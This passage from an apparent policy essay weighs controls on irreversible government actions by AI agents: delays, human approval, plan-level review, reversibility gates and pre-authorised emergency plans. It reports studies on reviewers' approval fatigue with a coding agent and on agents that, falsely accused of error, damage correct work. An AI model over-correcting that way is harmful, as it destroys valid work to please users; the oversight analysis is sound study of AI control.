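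| Lethal force, or changing who may vote | May not decide or act |

Waghmare and Sufi treat any action missing from such a list as irreversible until someone classifies it. This default is sensible because an agency under pressure would otherwise have a reason to leave awkward actions off the list.

A mandatory delay would have mattered most in the El Salvador case. In April 2025, three weeks after the planes had left, the Supreme Court held that the government must give people notice and time to go to court before deporting them under the Alien Enemies Act. A system that withheld the passenger list until the notice period had passed could have kept the men within reach of American courts, provided officials could not bypass it by writing out the list by hand.

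Requiring human approval would have helped less in other cases. People ordered the boat strikes. Roosevelt ordered the internment, Congress supported it and the Supreme Court upheld Korematsu's conviction. An approval requirement helps only if the approver is independent enough to refuse. Requiring Congress's approval before officials committed any money to building the border wall would probably have been enough, since both chambers voted against the emergency.

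O'Keefe applies similar reasoning to whole AI systems. He writes that advance approval by Congress matters most where later remedies are limited. Congress could not vote on every deportation or demolition, but it could decide which kinds of irreversible action an approved system may prepare and who must sign them.

Approval also fails if people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. The researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous one, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

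Having the testers review commands as well as the checker would have helped very little, because they stopped only six commands that it missed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the checker, which is part of a product it sells. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so officials with more at stake might do better. But volume would still be a problem, because if a government's agents took 100,000 actions a day and 0.8 percent were irreversible, reviewers would face 800 decisions daily.

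Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of the plans its coding agent presented, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People may read a plan more carefully because it explains what the agent is trying to do. An official could review one plan to requisition 40 shipments, with the irreversible steps marked, instead of approving 40 orders one by one. An automated checker could then stop any step that departed from the plan.

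A blanket ban on irreversible steps would hurt performance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocked any change it could find no adequate way to reverse. Average scores on customer service tasks improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject. The strongest model's score on airline tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54, presumably because the gate also blocked changes that customers needed. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some loss might be worth accepting where a mistake could kill someone.

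A gate that lets an action through on evidence looks more promising than one that refuses outright. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that were falsely accused of error after doing a task correctly. Many then damaged the correct work. Blocking destructive steps until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72 percent. In government, such a gate could stop an agent from deleting valid permits when an official insists they are fraudulent, but not if the same official can confirm the order.

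Automatic expiry makes controls on irreversible actions more important. An administration that expects to lose a power in 30 days has a reason to start with actions whose effects will last beyond the deadline. It might sell seized goods instead of storing them, or sign construction contracts in the first week. Without a separate rule for irreversible steps, a short deadline could lead officials to do more lasting harm early on than they would if they expected to keep the power.

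### When the emergency demands the irreversible act

The obvious objection is that emergencies often leave no time for approval. Firefighters may have to demolish a house to stop a fire, and a pilot may have minutes to decide whether to shoot down a hijacked plane. Waiting for a signature is also irreversible if people die in the meantime. In the medicine example, the harm from delay can easily outweigh the option value of waiting.

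But approval can come years before the emergency. In May 2011 the Mississippi River threatened Cairo, Illinois, and the US Army Corps of Engineers blew up a levee on the opposite bank to lower the river. The water flooded about 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland. Congress had authorized this in 1928, the government had long ago bought the right to flood the land, and a written plan set the river level at which the Corps could act. Missouri sued to stop the explosion. Over three days, a trial judge, an appeals court and the Supreme Court all refused to block it. The Corps set off the charges the following night, after residents had left.

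Under such a plan, an AI system could forecast the river, check that everyone had left and warn officials when the water reached the agreed level, but a person would still give the order. Governments could write similar plans for other emergency actions they can foresee needing, such as destroying infected livestock or cutting power to part of a city. Each plan would state the conditions for acting, the least damaging option to try first and what the people affected would receive.

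Plans do not cover dangers that nobody foresaw. For those, a statute could let a named official take one irreversible step without prior approval, after recording why waiting would do more harm than acting. As with the override of a machine's stop, the official could use this permission only once, and a court would review its use soon afterwards. These limits would keep one hurried decision from becoming a standing program, as the boat strikes did after September 2025, but they would not bring back anyone the official had wrongly killed.

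Planning did not guarantee fair compensation in Missouri either. The flood destroyed Pinhook, a small Black farming village inside the floodway, and its residents spent years seeking public money to rebuild together elsewhere.
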